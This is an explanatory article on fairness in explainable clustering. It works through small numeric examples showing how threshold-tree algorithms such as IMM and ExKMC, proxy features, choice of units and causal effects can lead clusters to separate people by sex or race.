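# Fairness in explainable clustering: how biased features shape clusters, and what constraints can do about it

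## What is explainable clustering, and why does fairness come up?

Clustering sorts a collection of things into groups, or clusters, whose members resemble one another. An algorithm finds the groups from the data, usually after an analyst has chosen how many there should be. Explainable clustering also requires a short list of readable rules that show why each thing was placed in its group. When the things are people, fairness becomes a concern because the algorithm can end up dividing them by sex or race, even when the facts it uses seem unrelated to either.

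Organisations cluster people for many purposes, including bank lending, recruitment, staff performance management, student evaluation and college admissions (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026, *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*). *Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two traditions behind such uses. In operations research, a planner clusters residents to decide where to put schools, hospitals or fire stations. The clustering cost is roughly the distance people have to travel, which is what the planner wants to reduce. In machine learning, an analyst clusters data to find structure in it. The cost is then only a stand-in for what the analyst wants, and there is no agreed right answer to check the result against. These clusters still have consequences for people. For instance, a company that segments a market may show one segment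 adverts for better-paid jobs than another.

### Features, centres and costs

A clustering algorithm treats each person as a list of numbers, one for each feature. Suppose an analyst wants to divide four jobseekers into two clusters (k = 2). The first feature is years of unbroken employment, and the second is weekly hours of support needed. The two women are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the two men are at (10, 0) and (10, 4). Sex is not a feature, so the algorithm uses only these eight numbers.

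Distance measures how different two people are. It is usually measured in a straight line, so the women at (0,0) and (0,4) are 4 apart, and the woman at (0,0) is about 10.8 from the man at (10,4). A centre is a point that represents a whole cluster. In k-means, the most common clustering method, the centre is the average of the cluster's members. The average of the two women is (0,2), which matches neither woman's record.

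Three ways of scoring a clustering dominate the field. Write d for the distance from a person to the centre of that person's cluster.

- The k-means cost is the sum of d² over everybody.
- The k-median cost is the sum of d over everybody.
- The k-centre cost is the single largest d.

In each case the algorithm looks for the centres and the assignment of people to them that minimise the cost. Because k-means squares distances, long ones count disproportionately, so one person 10 away from a centre adds as much as twenty-five people who are each 2 away. Dickerson and colleagues note that, where distance is a burden on people, k-median is the utilitarian choice because it minimises the total burden. The k-centre cost depends only on whoever is worst off, an approach that follows the philosopher John Rawls.

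Either feature can split the four jobseekers into two pairs. Splitting by feature 1 puts the women in one cluster and the men in the other. The centres are (0,2) and (10,2), each person is 2 from their cluster's centre, and the k-means cost is 4 × 2² = 16. Splitting by feature 2 puts the two people who need no support in one cluster and the two who need four hours in the other. The centres are then (5,0) and (5,4), each person is 5 from their cluster's centre, and the cost is 4 × 5² = 100. The split by feature 1 is also better under the other two scores.

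| Cost | Split by feature 1 (employment) | Split by feature 2 (support) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 16 | 100 |
| k-median | 8 | 20 |
| k-centre | 2 | 5 |

(Some versions of k-centre require the centre to be an actual member of the cluster. The last row would then read 4 and 10.)

Four people can form two clusters in only seven ways, and none has a score below 16. Pairing each woman with the man who differs from her on both features gives 116, and separating any one person from the other three gives about 77. The clustering with the lowest score therefore separates the sexes completely.

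Checking every possible clustering of thousands of people is infeasible, and finding the best k-means clustering is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists expect no fast method that always succeeds. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from a set of centres, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. This can end in a clustering that isn't the best. Started from (5,0) and (5,4), the algorithm would stay at the split by support hours and never find the better one, so analysts commonly run it from several random starts and keep the best result.

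### Rules that a person can read

Clusters are easy to draw on paper when the data has two features, but with forty it is hard to say what the members of a cluster have in common. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a supermarket that groups its customers. The boundary between two groups may depend on every feature at once, which leaves no concise way to explain why a particular customer is in one group. *ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) observes that the best available explanation is often just that the customer is closer to this centre than to the others. That explanation is true but gives little information about which features mattered.

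One way to make clustering explainable is to use a threshold tree, a decision tree in which each node tests whether one feature is at most some number. A data point starts at the top, goes left or right according to each result, and ends at a leaf labeled with a cluster. The tests along its path explain why it was assigned to that cluster. In the basic version, the tree has one leaf for each of the k clusters, so no explanation needs more than k − 1 tests, however many features the data contain. The choice of tests depends on how the tree is built, and on many datasets the tree can only approximate the optimal clustering.

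For two clusters, the tree is a single question. For the four jobseekers, "feature 1 ≤ 5" puts both women in one cluster and both men in the other. This is exactly the clustering with the lowest k-means cost, so the tree makes the clusters readable without raising that cost. The split by support hours is just as explainable, using "feature 2 ≤ 2", but minimizing the k-means cost selects the tree that separates the sexes.

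*Interpretable Clustering* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists three groups that want such rules. Developers need to find errors, people who use the results need to judge whether they make sense in their own field, and regulators need to ask about discrimination and responsibility. (Hu and colleagues use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, as does most of the field.) A readable rule may not settle the regulators' questions.

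### A correct rule for an unfair clustering

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, that should not determine outcomes, and the people who share a value of it form a protected group. A proxy is a feature that is not protected but has a statistical tie to a protected attribute. *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of height. Men are on average taller than women, so someone who decides by height can discriminate by sex without recording it. Among the four jobseekers, years of unbroken employment is a perfect proxy for sex, because it is 0 for both women and 10 for both men. Weekly hours of support has no statistical tie to sex, because one woman and one man have each value.

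Chierichetti and colleagues take their idea of fairness from the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which goes back to the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Informally, they say that decisions should not explicitly use protected attributes and that outcomes should not differ disproportionately between protected groups. The employment split meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on how the clusters are used. If a job centre offers paid placements only to the cluster with steady work histories, both men get the offer and neither woman does.

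So deleting the protected attribute does not solve the problem. Chierichetti and colleagues make this point about "colorblind" clustering in general, and Mantuano and colleagues call removing the sensitive feature generally ineffective. They cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) of a decision support system for college admissions. Removing race from that system made the top-ranked pool of applicants less diverse without improving its academic merit. Mantuano and colleagues also built a small example with 21 points in two dimensions and three protected groups of equal size. They computed the optimal three clusters exactly, and each cluster contained a single group. Clusters with equal shares of all three groups were possible but scored worse on the clustering objective.

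These cases were constructed so that the groups would separate, but *Faces of Joblessness in Ireland* (Browne, Immervoll and colleagues, 2018) provides a real counterpart. The team studied working-age people in Ireland with no job or only a weak attachment to work, a little under half of the working-age population. They scored each person on six barriers to employment: low skills, poor health, care responsibilities, thin work experience, weak financial incentives and scarce jobs. A statistical clustering method then sorted people into eleven groups by their combinations of barriers. Sex entered only through the scarce-jobs barrier, because the team estimated each person's risk of finding no work from region, age group, education and gender. The team labelled the groups after looking at who was in them, and six of the labels name a sex, including "Mothers with limited work experience and with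 care responsibilities" and "Labour-market inactive men with health limitations". Together these six groups hold 58% of the people in the study. A companion OECD paper, *Faces of joblessness in Finland*, found eight groups, among them "female carers".

The Irish labels are summaries, so a group with "women" in its name may well include some men. The study aimed to match support to need, not to ration it, and knowing that one group consists largely of mothers who lack childcare helps with that. Browne and colleagues warn against treating "women" as one category, because the obstacles women face differ so much. A cluster made up mostly of one sex is therefore not harmful in itself. But the Irish groups show that barriers such as care duties and work history can sort people substantially by sex in real survey data. An agency that gave its best programme to only some of these groups would be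 distributing it unequally between men and women, whether or not it meant to.

The explanation "feature 1 ≤ 5" is short and correctly describes all four people. But it does not mention sex, so a reader who did not know that employment history correlates with sex in these data could easily approve it. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that some treat explanation as enough to guarantee fairness. They disagree, because people can fully examine a transparent model and still judge it unfair. They also distinguish between using explanations to observe how fair a system is and using them to change it. A threshold tree can help with observing because it shows which feature determined the clusters, so critics can object to that feature, but changing the clusters takes a further step.

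### The problem as stated in 2020

Frost and colleagues described that further step in the conclusion of a paper mostly about how much closer a threshold tree comes to ordinary k-means when it may have more leaves than clusters. Because their algorithm works directly on features, they wrote, any biases in the features or the data "may also propagate and lead to biased clusters". As future work, they proposed an explainable clustering algorithm that enforces fairness either in the selection of features or in the composition of the clusters. In *Interpretable Fair Clustering*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote that interpretable methods still typically assumed unbiased data, while fair methods generally did not explain their clusters in a readable way.

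The four jobseekers show how the two proposals differ. An analyst who selects features would drop employment history because it is a proxy. Using support hours alone, k-means puts the two people who need none in one cluster and the two who need four in the other. An analyst who controls composition would keep both features and require one woman and one man in each cluster. Only two of the seven possible clusterings meet this requirement. Their k-means objective values are 100 and 116, and the one with the lower value is again the split by support hours.

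Dropping a feature and constraining the clusters' composition produce the same clusters here, explained by the same rule, "feature 2 ≤ 2", but only the constraint guarantees their composition. Dropping a feature works here because the remaining one happens to have no connection with sex, and nothing in the procedure checks the result. The constraint requires the analyst to know and use everyone's sex. Either way, the k-means cost measured on both original features rises from 16 to 100, a little over six times the minimum.

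## How does a threshold tree decide which features define the clusters?

A single question reproduced the k-means clusters of the four jobseekers exactly, but only because one feature separated the two groups. On most data, the boundary between clusters depends on several features, so any cut on one feature leaves some people on the wrong side. An algorithm that builds a threshold tree has to choose which people to misplace, and that choice determines which features appear in the rules.

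### One cut, worked through

The first algorithm with a proven limit on the damage was Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), from Dasgupta and colleagues. It works in four steps.

1. Run ordinary k-means, keep its k centres, and label each person with the nearest one. This is the reference clustering.
2. Go through every feature and every threshold that leaves at least one centre on each side. For each such cut, count the mistakes, meaning the people who land on the opposite side from their own centre.
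3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes. Set the misplaced people aside, so that later cuts do not count them again.
4. Repeat on each side until every part holds exactly one centre.

Suppose six jobseekers are described by the same two features as before, years of unbroken employment and weekly hours of support needed. A is at (0, 0), B at (0, 6), C at (6, 0), D at (4, 10), E at (10, 4) and F at (10, 10). The best two k-means clusters are A, B and C, centred at (2, 2), and D, E and F, centred at (8, 8). The sum of squared distances from the points to their centres is 96. A cut must separate the two centres, so its threshold lies between 2 and 8 on either feature, which allows only six different splits.

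| Cut | Separated from their centre | k-means cost of the split |
|---|---|---|
| years ≤ 3 | C | 117 |
| years ≤ 5 | C and D | about 123 |
| years ≤ 7 | D | 117 |
| hours ≤ 3 | B | 117 |
| hours ≤ 5 | B and E | about 123 |
| hours ≤ 7 | E | 117 |

The halfway point between the centres, where someone might cut by eye, is the worst choice on both features. Four cuts make only one mistake each, and IMM picks one of them. The published pseudocode has no rule for ties, so a program that scans the features in order and keeps the first minimum would choose "years ≤ 3". C, with six years of work, then joins D, E and F, and the cost is 22% above the k-means cost. No single cut has a lower cost on these data.

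### The rest of the tree

With more than two clusters, IMM repeats the search inside each part. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with five clusters in two dimensions, where the four successive cuts make one, two, twelve and zero mistakes. Twelve was the fewest possible at the third cut. The algorithm does not look ahead or revise earlier cuts, so an early choice limits what later ones can achieve.

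For some datasets, a tree with k leaves must use a different feature for each of its k − 1 cuts to match the best clustering. Suppose each of k − 1 people has one trait that nobody else has, and one more person has none of these traits. Putting each person in a separate cluster gives zero error, but a tree that skips any one trait cannot separate the person who has it from the person who has none.

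An older and more obvious approach is to label each point with its k-means cluster and train a standard decision tree to predict the labels. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this can fail badly, using an example with two tight clouds of 500 points each, side by side, and two stray points far above them, one over each cloud. The best three clusters are the two clouds and the stray pair. A standard algorithm such as ID3 first picks the vertical cut between the clouds because it gives the most information about the labels, but this cut also splits the stray pair. With only three leaves, at least one stray point must then share a cluster with a cloud, and the total squared distance to the cluster centers grows without limit as the stray points move further up. IMM starts with the horizontal cut, which makes no mistakes.

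IMM's guarantee depends on the depth of the tree. If the longest path has H cuts, the k-means cost is at most (8Hk + 2) times the reference cost, and for k-medians the factor is 2H + 1. The reasoning is roughly as follows. A misplaced person ends up with another centre in the same part of the tree, so the extra distance is at most the spread of the centres in that part. Since IMM chose the cut with the fewest mistakes, every other cut between those centres would have misplaced at least as many people. That is only possible if many people were already far from their own centres, which means the reference cost was already high. Summing this comparison over the levels of the tree gives the factor H.

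For ten clusters and a tree nine cuts deep, the upper limit on the tree's k-means cost is 722 times the reference cost. A cost that high would be unacceptable, but trees rarely reach it in practice.

### More leaves than clusters

Frost and colleagues tested IMM on real data and extended it. Their algorithm, ExKMC, starts from the IMM tree with k leaves and keeps splitting leaves until the tree has k′ leaves, a number the user sets. There are still only k clusters, so several leaves can share a label.

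Each new split should lower the cost, but recomputing the k-means cost for every candidate is slow, because moving people between clusters moves the centres. ExKMC avoids this by freezing the reference centres μ₁, …, μₖ and using a surrogate cost:

surrogate cost = Σ over leaves L of [ minᵢ Σ over x in L of ‖x − μᵢ‖² ]

ExKMC labels each leaf independently with the reference centre that has the smallest sum of squared distances to the people in that leaf. The surrogate cost is the total of these sums over all leaves. At each step, ExKMC finds the best cut within every leaf and makes the one that reduces the surrogate cost most.

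In the six-person example, the cut "years ≤ 3" puts A and B in one leaf, at a surrogate cost of 28 with the centre (2, 2). The other four are in the second leaf, at a cost of 116 with the centre (8, 8), which brings the total to 144. C alone accounts for 68 of the 116. ExKMC then adds a third leaf by splitting one of these two. Splitting A from B would not reduce the cost, since both are already assigned to their nearest centre. Splitting the second leaf at "hours ≤ 3" isolates C, who can then be assigned to the first cluster at a cost of 20. The total falls to 96 and the tree reproduces the k-means clusters exactly, but the rule for the first cluster is longer. It now includes people with at most three years of work, plus those with more than three years who need at most three hours of support.

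The surrogate cost never rises as the tree grows, because both halves of a split leaf could keep the old label and leave the total unchanged. ExKMC changes a label only if doing so lowers the surrogate cost. The true k-means cost is never above the surrogate, because a cluster's average is at least as good a centre as any frozen point. After the first cut above, the true cost is 117 and the surrogate is 144. If the tree grows until every person has a separate leaf, it must match the reference clustering.

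Frost and colleagues tested the method on ten real datasets and two synthetic ones, setting k to the number of known classes. The smallest was the Iris dataset, with four measurements for each of 150 flowers, and the largest real one had 581,012 plots of forest. They compared the trees with a standard k-means program run from ten random starts. IMM trees with k leaves generally had a k-means objective within 5–30% of the program's. Expanding them to between 2k and 4k leaves brought the objective within 1–2% on eleven of the twelve datasets.

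The exception was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. The IMM tree had a very high clustering cost there, and extra leaves helped but did not close the gap. Frost and colleagues suspect that pixels are the wrong features, which seems right, because the brightness of one pixel is little help in telling whether a picture shows a frog or a lorry. Words work better as features. On four topics from a collection of newsgroup posts, the IMM tree defined four clusters with three words, and the expanded tree used seven words and eight leaves to follow the topics more closely.

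These results show that small trees often suffice when single features are informative. But most of the datasets describe things like wines, frog calls and handwritten digits, so the results are weaker evidence about records of people's work, health and income, where groups may overlap much more.

### The price of explainability

The experiments leave open how bad things can get. Dasgupta and colleagues called the answer the price of explainability: the worst-case ratio, over all datasets, between the cost of the best tree with k leaves and the cost of the best clustering of any kind. For k-medians the question is now nearly closed. (In these results the k-medians distance adds up the differences on each feature, so A and F are 20 apart, not 14.1.)

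The random-threshold algorithm picks a feature and a threshold uniformly at random, keeps the cut if it separates two centres that are still together, and repeats until every centre is separate. It chooses cuts using only the centres, not the data on individual people. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) proved that the algorithm's expected cost is at most 1 + H(k−1) times the reference cost, where k is the number of clusters and H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1). This factor is 2 for two clusters, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred.

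Random cuts work because they tend to separate a person from distant centres early and leave the nearest one. The chance that a random threshold falls between a person and a given centre is proportional to the distance between them. The person ends up with a farther centre only if a cut removes the nearest one while others remain. Suppose the nearest centre is at distance 1 and the other k − 1 are at a much larger distance D, each in a different direction. The first cut removes the nearest centre with probability of about 1/((k−1)D), and the person then ends up with a centre at distance D. The expected increase in distance from the first cut is therefore about 1/(k−1), which doesn't depend on D because a larger possible loss is proportionally less likely.

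Once one distant centre is gone, the same calculation gives 1/(k−2) for the next cut, and so on up to 1 for the last. The total is H(k−1), and adding the original distance of 1 gives 1 + H(k−1). Several research groups had found this argument for centres that lie in separate directions. Gupta and colleagues proved the harder part, that no other arrangement of centres is worse. They also give a simpler proof of a slightly looser bound, in which each possible cut is assigned a random time and the cuts happen in order of those times.

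IMM has no such protection, because it counts mistakes without weighing how far each misplaced person is from their new cluster's center. Its worst case for k-medians does grow in proportion to k.

In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than choosing thresholds at random. Gupta and colleagues constructed datasets on which every tree with k leaves has a clustering objective nearly ln k times the optimum, and H(k−1) is also close to ln k when k is large.

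| | Some tree always costs at most | On some data every tree costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| k-medians, 2 clusters | 2 times the optimum | 2 − 1/d times |
| k-medians, k clusters | 1 + H(k−1) times | nearly ln k times |
| k-means, 2 clusters | 4 times | 3(1 − 1/d)² times |
| k-means, k clusters | order of k ln ln k times | order of k times |

(Here d is the number of features. The rows for two clusters come from Dasgupta and colleagues.)

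The loss from using a threshold tree is much larger for k-means. The chance of losing the near centre is still inversely proportional to D, but the damage now grows with D², so the two no longer cancel and uniform random cuts can be arbitrarily bad. The algorithms that work for k-means draw their cuts from a more complicated distribution. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds is small, since ln ln k is only about 1.5 for a hundred clusters, and Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is the true one.

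An analyst who can tolerate a few extra clusters can get around the k-means bound. Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Explainable k-means. Don’t be greedy, plant bigger trees!*, let the tree form (1 + δ)k clusters, for some δ between 0 and 1, and compared its cost with that of the best k clusters. This lowers the bound on the ratio of the two costs from roughly k to roughly the square of log k. The extra clusters are separate groups, unlike the extra leaves in ExKMC, which share k labels.

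A practical drawback of random thresholds is that two runs on the same data can produce different rules. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent called Algorithmist proved that a deterministic algorithm can achieve the same 1 + H(k−1) factor. If random trees meet the bound on average, at least one tree must meet it, and the agent showed that a search over a limited set of thresholds finds the best tree. The search runs in polynomial time only when the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. Algorithmist also used the fact that random thresholds are chosen without looking at individual records, so any method that chooses centres while protecting the privacy of those records becomes a private explainable clustering method when random cuts follow it. These results did not change the gap for k-means.

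### When the data are easy to explain

Worst-case bounds must hold for every dataset, even one designed by an adversary. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gave the first bounds that depend on the data. It assumes that the data come from K populations, each with its own mean, and that extreme values are rare in each. Its explainability-to-noise ratio, q, measures how well single features separate the populations. Each pair of populations is scored on the feature where their means differ most relative to the average deviation on that feature, and q is the lowest score of any pair.

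Their algorithm is a version of IMM for populations. At each step it makes the cut least likely to separate a random member from the mean of that member's population, and it needs only the means and the typical deviations. In k-medians terms its price is at most

1 + c₁αq / (exp(c₂q / (2(K−1))) − 1)

where c₁ and c₂ describe how quickly extreme values thin out and α how evenly sized the populations are. Take three populations of equal size and set all three constants to 1. The bound is then about 3.0 for q = 5, 1.9 for q = 10 and 1.14 for q = 20. Random thresholds guarantee 2.5 for three clusters whatever the data. So choosing the best-looking cut at each step has the better guarantee when the populations are far apart, and random cuts have the better one when they overlap. Fleissner and colleagues put the crossover at a q of around K log K. This helps to explain why Frost and colleagues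 found such low costs in practice, but a gap of twenty average deviations is very wide, and for populations that blur into each other the new bound offers little.

### Clusters without centres

IMM, ExKMC and random thresholds all need centres, and some clusterings have none. In a standard example, two interlocking crescents, the average of a crescent may lie outside it, and k-means cuts across both. *SPEX* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) replaces the centres with a network of links between data points. One version links every pair of points in the same reference cluster, so it can imitate any clustering. Another links each point to its nearest neighbours and needs no reference clustering.

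SpEx then searches for a threshold cut that breaks few links relative to how many links each side has. Without this adjustment, the cut that breaks the fewest links would often separate just one outlier from the rest. A theorem from spectral graph theory, which relates the cuts of a network to its geometry, guarantees that a good threshold cut exists whenever linked points are much closer together than points in general.

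Argov and Wagner show that the older methods also choose cuts in networks. IMM, with a small modification, links each point to its centre and breaks as few of those links as possible. Standard decision trees come close to breaking as many links as possible between points in different clusters. They have no penalty for splitting a cluster, which is why ID3 separated the stray pair.

Argov and Wagner compared the trees with the known classes on eight datasets, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On a dataset of four flower measurements, a SpEx tree scored 0.58, against 0.63 for the spectral clustering it imitated. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the tree scored 0.22 against 0.75 for its reference clustering, though a standard decision tree scored 0.03. The digits had 512 features produced by a neural network, none of which means much alone. SpEx has no worst-case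 bound, and Argov and Wagner recommend other methods when the reference is k-means. The drop on the digits shows that an "explainable" tree with one leaf per cluster can be easy to read and still describe its reference clustering poorly.

### Who falls on which side

Suppose that, of the six jobseekers, A, B and E are women and C, D and F are men. Four cuts tied for the fewest mistakes, and all four had a clustering cost of 117.

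| Cut | At or below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| years ≤ 3 | 2 women, 0 men | 1 woman, 3 men |
| years ≤ 7 | 2 women, 2 men | 1 woman, 1 man |
| hours ≤ 3 | 1 woman, 1 man | 2 women, 2 men |
| hours ≤ 7 | 3 women, 1 man | 0 women, 2 men |

Two of these cuts give each cluster as many women as men, and the other two create a cluster with only one sex. IMM ranks all four equally because each makes one mistake. A program that scans the columns in order picks "years ≤ 3" and produces an all-female cluster. If the analyst had stored the hours column first, the same program would have picked "hours ≤ 3" and produced equal shares of women and men. Choosing a threshold at random gives a one-in-three chance of equal shares and the same chance of a single-sex cluster.

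Extra leaves don't help with this. ExKMC's third leaf restores the k-means clusters, here one with two women and one man and the other with two men and one woman. With other data, the k-means clusters might separate the sexes completely, as they did for the first four jobseekers, and a larger tree would then reproduce that separation more closely. The cut that best meets the tree's objective may also fall on a proxy, and the objective doesn't penalise that. For the six jobseekers, an algorithm could break the tie in favour of equal shares without worsening the objective, but only if it had the data on everyone's sex and the instruction to compare shares that fairness-aware trees add.

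## How does bias in the features reach the clusters?

A threshold tree copies its reference clustering, so when a tree separates women from men, the separation usually begins in the distances that k-means works with. The squared distance between two people is a sum with one term for each feature:

‖x − y‖² = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²

The squared distance between two people has no term for sex, but average differences between women and men still affect it. Suppose women and men differ by Δ on average on some feature, and both sexes are equally spread out around their averages. Then the squared distance between a woman and a man is, on average, Δ² larger than between two people of the same sex. Each feature with such a gap adds its own Δ².

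The same sum determines which clusters have the lowest k-means cost. Start with everyone in one cluster and divide it in two, with a people on one side and b on the other. The cost falls by

saving = ab/(a + b) × Σ over features of (difference between the two clusters' averages)²

The best split is the one that reduces the squared error most. For the four jobseekers from the start, a single cluster centred at (5, 2) has a squared error of 116, of which employment accounts for 100 and support for 16. Splitting by sex puts two people in each cluster, with average employment 10 years apart, and reduces the error by 10² = 100. Splitting by support hours reduces it by only 4² = 16. The best split therefore separates the sexes, because most of the spread in the data is in employment, which is a proxy for sex.

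### The choice of units

That spread depends on the units. If the analyst divides feature 1 by 5, so that it counts five-year blocks, the women stay at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and the men move to (2, 0) and (2, 4). This changes the clustering costs even though nobody's work history has changed.

| Unit for employment | Cost of splitting by sex | Cost of splitting by support |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 16 | 14,400 |
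| Years | 16 | 100 |
| Blocks of 2.5 years | 16 | 16 |
| Blocks of 5 years | 16 | 4 |

With five-year blocks, the optimal clustering changes from fully separated to fully balanced at 2.5 years, where the gap between the sexes equals the gap in support.

Analysts usually deal with units by standardising, which means dividing each feature by its standard deviation. Here the standard deviations are 5 and 2. After standardising, everyone is exactly 1 away from the average on both features, both splits have a total squared distance of 4 to their cluster centres, and the random start of Lloyd's algorithm determines which split it returns. Standardising removes the effect of units, but it is still a decision about weights, since it gives a proxy the same weight as a feature that bears directly on the purpose of the clustering.

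Changing a feature's units does not affect how a single cut in a tree divides people, because "employment ≤ 5 years" and "employment ≤ 60 months" are the same split. It can change the reference clustering, though, so a tree built to imitate that clustering still depends on the analyst's choice of units.

### Small gaps add up

With employment in five-year blocks, the balanced split, which divides people by support, has a cost of 4, against 16 for the split by sex. Now suppose the data include four more proxies, each 0 for women and 2 for men. Each added proxy raises the cost of splitting by support by 4 and doesn't change the cost of splitting by sex. With five proxies in total, the balanced split has a cost of 20, so separating the sexes has the lower cost again, even though the gap on each proxy is only half as wide as the gap in support hours.

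Real proxies are noisier. Suppose the sexes are equal in number, each feature follows a bell curve within each sex, and the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. Someone guessing sex from one such feature would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a hundred of these features, unrelated to one another within each sex, the group averages are 3 standard deviations apart, and the best two-cluster k-means solution on a large sample would put about 93% of people on their own sex's side. An analyst could therefore check every feature separately, find nothing alarming, and still get clusters that nearly reproduce the split by sex.

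Near-duplicate features add weight to whatever they measure. Entering the same feature twice counts its term in the squared distance twice, which is equivalent to multiplying the feature by √2. A dataset with several columns about work history and one about health therefore gives work history a large weight that perhaps nobody intended.

### Errors, small groups and codes

A proxy can be accurate, but other gaps in the data come from how it is measured. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, point out that police data reflect what people report and whom the authorities charge, which is not the same as who offends, and that the disparities are not random. If residents of two districts each commit four offences, but the police record half of them in one district and a quarter in the other, the recorded counts are 2 and 1. That gap enters the squared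 distance like any other, even though the residents' behaviour is identical.

Random error can affect clusters even when a group's average score is right. If a questionnaire measures health less reliably for people answering in a second language, their individual scores may scatter around the correct average. People in equally good health then land in different clusters, and members of the group are, on average, further from their cluster centres.

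A group can also be too small to attract a centre, however accurate the data. Imagine one feature, with 50 people at 0, another 50 at 4, and a minority of 10 people at 10, and an analyst who wants two clusters. Giving the minority its own centre forces the two halves of the majority to share one at 2, for a cost of 400. Merging the minority with the people at 4 puts the shared centre at 5, for a cost of 50 × 1² + 10 × 5² = 300. So the merger wins, even though the minority is 6 away from its nearest neighbours and the two halves of the majority are only 4 apart. Each minority member ends up 5 from the centre, while nobody in the majority is more than 1 away. With 15 members instead of 10, the minority would have had its own cluster. (Cost fairness, a later subject, is aimed at this kind of inequality.)

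Bias can also enter through the analyst's decisions about which features to collect, how to weight them, and how to turn categories into numbers. If "single", "married" and "widowed" become 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from single to widowed is four times the squared distance from single to married. This ratio has no basis in marital status, but the algorithm computes distances only from the codes.

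### What leaving out the protected attribute achieves

Deleting sex from the data has some effect, but less than people hope. In *Fair Clustering: A Causal Perspective*, Bayer, Plečko and colleagues (2023) use a causal diagram with four parts to work out exactly what it achieves. X is the protected attribute. W stands for mediators, which are features that X may influence, such as occupation. Z stands for confounders, which are features that are correlated with X but not influenced by it, such as age or region. C is the cluster that the algorithm assigns.

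The diagram allows three links between X and C:

- The direct effect is the change in someone's chance of landing in a cluster if X changed and the mediators stayed as they were.
- The indirect effect is the change if X stayed the same and the mediators took the values they would have had under the other X.
- The spurious effect is the part of the difference that comes from confounders, for instance because one group mostly lives in certain regions.

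With signs arranged to run in the same direction, these add up to the whole difference between the two groups' shares in the cluster. Writing x₀ and x₁ for the groups, the direct effect on cluster c is

Σ over z and w of [P(c | x₁, z, w) − P(c | x₀, z, w)] · P(w | x₀, z) · P(z)

Each bracket compares people who have the same z and w and differ only in the protected attribute X. An algorithm that never receives X cannot treat them differently, so every bracket is zero and the sum is zero. This proves the lemma that X has no direct effect on a clustering made without it.

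In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a recorded outcome, removing sex from the features does not guarantee that direct bias is gone. Bayer and colleagues use the example of predicting salary from occupation. If employers pay women less than men for the same job, the recorded salaries already reflect that discrimination. A model trained without data on sex still has to fit those salaries, and since occupation correlates with sex, it reproduces the direct bias by predicting lower pay in occupations where many women work. Clustering has no recorded outcome to fit, so direct bias cannot return in this way.

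The indirect effect remains because it depends on how features are related in the world, as well as on the algorithm. Its formula contains the difference P(w | x₁, z) − P(w | x₀, z), which deleting a column does not change. If sex influences work history among the four jobseekers, for example because women take the career breaks when children arrive, the split by employment has a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 100 percentage points.

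The lemma also concerns only the direct effect. Bayer and colleagues class salary as a mediator in their analysis of the Adult data, a standard extract from the 1994 US census. Any pay discrimination in those salaries would therefore reach the clusters as an indirect effect, and the direct effect would still be zero.

Forcing the clusters into balance can create a direct effect. Suppose ten people of one race and ten of another have identical browsing habits, but eight of the first group live in country A and two in country B, while the reverse is true of the second group. An algorithm that clusters by habits and country puts 80% of the first group and 20% of the second in cluster 1, and the whole difference is spurious. If cluster 1 must instead contain five people of each race, and as few people as possible are moved, three of the first group's eight in country A have to leave and three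 of the second group's eight in country B have to join. In country A, a member of the first group now has a 5 in 8 chance of being in cluster 1, and a member of the second group is certain to be. People with the same country and habits get different clusters because of race. Averaged over both countries, the direct effect is 37.5 percentage points.

A balanced clustering need not have this flaw: the split by support hours balances the four jobseekers without using sex at all.

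Bayer and colleagues tested these effects on the Adult data and on COMPAS, a set of records about American defendants. The protected attribute was race in one dataset and sex in the other, and they made two clusters in each. Clustering on every variable produced large effects of every kind. Leaving out the protected attribute nearly eliminated the direct effect but left noticeable indirect and spurious effects. Balanced clustering brought the overall difference close to zero, though small direct and indirect effects remained. Their own method also adjusts the features before clustering, so it is relevant to the question of cleaning up proxies.

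All of this depends on the causal diagram being right, as they acknowledge. They treat economic region as a confounder. If housing discrimination affects where people of different races can live, region is a mediator, and the same disparity counts as an indirect effect instead of a spurious one. Anyone who accepts spurious effects but not indirect ones will then judge the same clusters differently.

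### Which features keep the groups apart

The causal accounting measures the size of the indirect effect but does not identify which features contribute most to it. Karra, Vardakas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Does Cluster Fairness Cost?*, approach that question by comparing an ordinary clustering with a fair one and examining the people whose cluster changed. They used four public datasets and left the protected attribute out of the clustering each time.

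| Dataset | People | Features | Attribute withheld | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,000 | 14 | Sex | 327 women, 673 men |
| Student | 600 | 30 | Sex | 354 female, 246 male |
| Bank | 1,000 | 16 | Marital status | 708 married, 292 single |
| Credit Card | 1,000 | 23 | Marital status | 447 married, 553 single |

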